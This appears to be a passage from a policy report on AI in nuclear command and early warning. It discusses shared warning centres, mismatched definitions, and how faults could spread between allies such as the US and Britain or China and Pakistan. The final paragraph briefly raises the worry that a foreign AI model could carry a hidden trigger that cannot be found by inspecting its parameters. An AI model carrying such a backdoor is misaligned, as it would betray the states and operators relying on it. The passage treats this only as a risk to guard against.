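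At the end of 1999, the United States and Russia went beyond notifications. Because people feared that computers would misread the year 2000, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at a temporary centre in Colorado. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging such data, but they never opened it. Both sides knew when the computer fault might appear and had the same interest in getting past that date. A temporary centre would not be enough for AI, because a model can fail on any day.

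India and Pakistan would also find a shared centre difficult because neither has missile-warning satellites to supply data. The United States and China both have them, but China might worry that sharing data would reveal how well its new system works.

#### Shared definitions

States can also agree to the same wording and mean different things by it. Brookings (2025) describes unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts in which the lack of shared definitions was an early obstacle. The two teams published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. They had also found that both sides wanted humans to control nuclear launch decisions, three months before Biden and Xi said so.

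Nuclear terms can also mean different things in different countries. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, which is narrower than the American meaning. If both countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, the United States might think the promise covered an intelligence centre and China might not. Shanahan (2026) says in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that no other nuclear state organises its nuclear decisions exactly as the United States does.

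Listing tasks would therefore be safer than translating "NC3" or "human in the loop". Two governments could agree, for example, that an officer must look at the original sensor data before anyone reports an attack to the leader. That rule could apply to the United States and Russia, which have warning satellites and radars. France has no warning system of its own, so it would need a rule about warnings from allies instead.

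India and Pakistan have less of a translation problem, because both armed forces do much of their work in English. They could still misunderstand each other about when control begins. A promise of human control over launch would not reassure India much if Pakistan gave crews the ability to fire early in a crisis.

### When partners share technology

Partners can pass on faults along with equipment. Britain and the United States are the best-documented case. British submarines carry Trident II missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy, and the warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire serves both countries. A design fault in the missile could leave both unable to fire, but it would not give either a false warning of attack.

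A mistake in missile warning could spread from one ally to another. If American software misread data from the radar at Fylingdales, Britain might receive the error as a warning from its closest ally. The two governments might then confer, find that they agreed, and treat data from one radar as two independent warnings. This is conjecture, because no public evidence shows that Britain receives AI-produced missile warnings from the United States. Even if it did, Britain's slow launch procedures would make a launch based on the mistake very unlikely, so the same failure could pose less risk in Britain than in the United States.

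Much less is known about Russia and China. In October 2019 Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, and Russian media reported a software contract worth about $60 million. Outsiders do not know what Russia delivered, whether China still uses it, or whether any of it involves machine learning. China has its own satellites and radars and could have replaced Russian software with its own years ago.

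If the Russian and Chinese warning systems share code, both might misjudge the same American missile test, and the United States would face two alerted rivals at once. But Russian help could also have made the Chinese system safer, because a new warning system would benefit from what Soviet engineers learned from the false alarm of 1983. There is no public evidence for either effect.

Pakistan has plenty of documented Chinese military equipment but no documented Chinese AI in its nuclear command. China has supplied fighters, air-defence missiles, an optical system for tracking missile tests and access to its BeiDou navigation satellites. In July 2025 an Indian deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian forces during the fighting that May. Pakistan denied receiving outside help, and both statements concern a conventional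 war.

A Chinese model might misclassify an Indian exercise as mobilisation, and China might pass the report to Pakistan. China could wait for better evidence, but Pakistan might move short-range nuclear missiles towards the front. The error would then be more dangerous in Pakistan than in China. Pakistan would also find it harder to check the report if China did not share the images behind it.

Mistrust can also stop safety technology from spreading. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001. The United States did not share its warhead locks, partly because doing so might have revealed how American weapons worked. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable Pakistan's weapons.

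A model from another country would raise the same suspicion, and Pakistani engineers could not rule out a hidden trigger by reading its parameters. States might more easily share test procedures and accounts of past failures. Pakistan could apply these to its own software without installing anyone else's.
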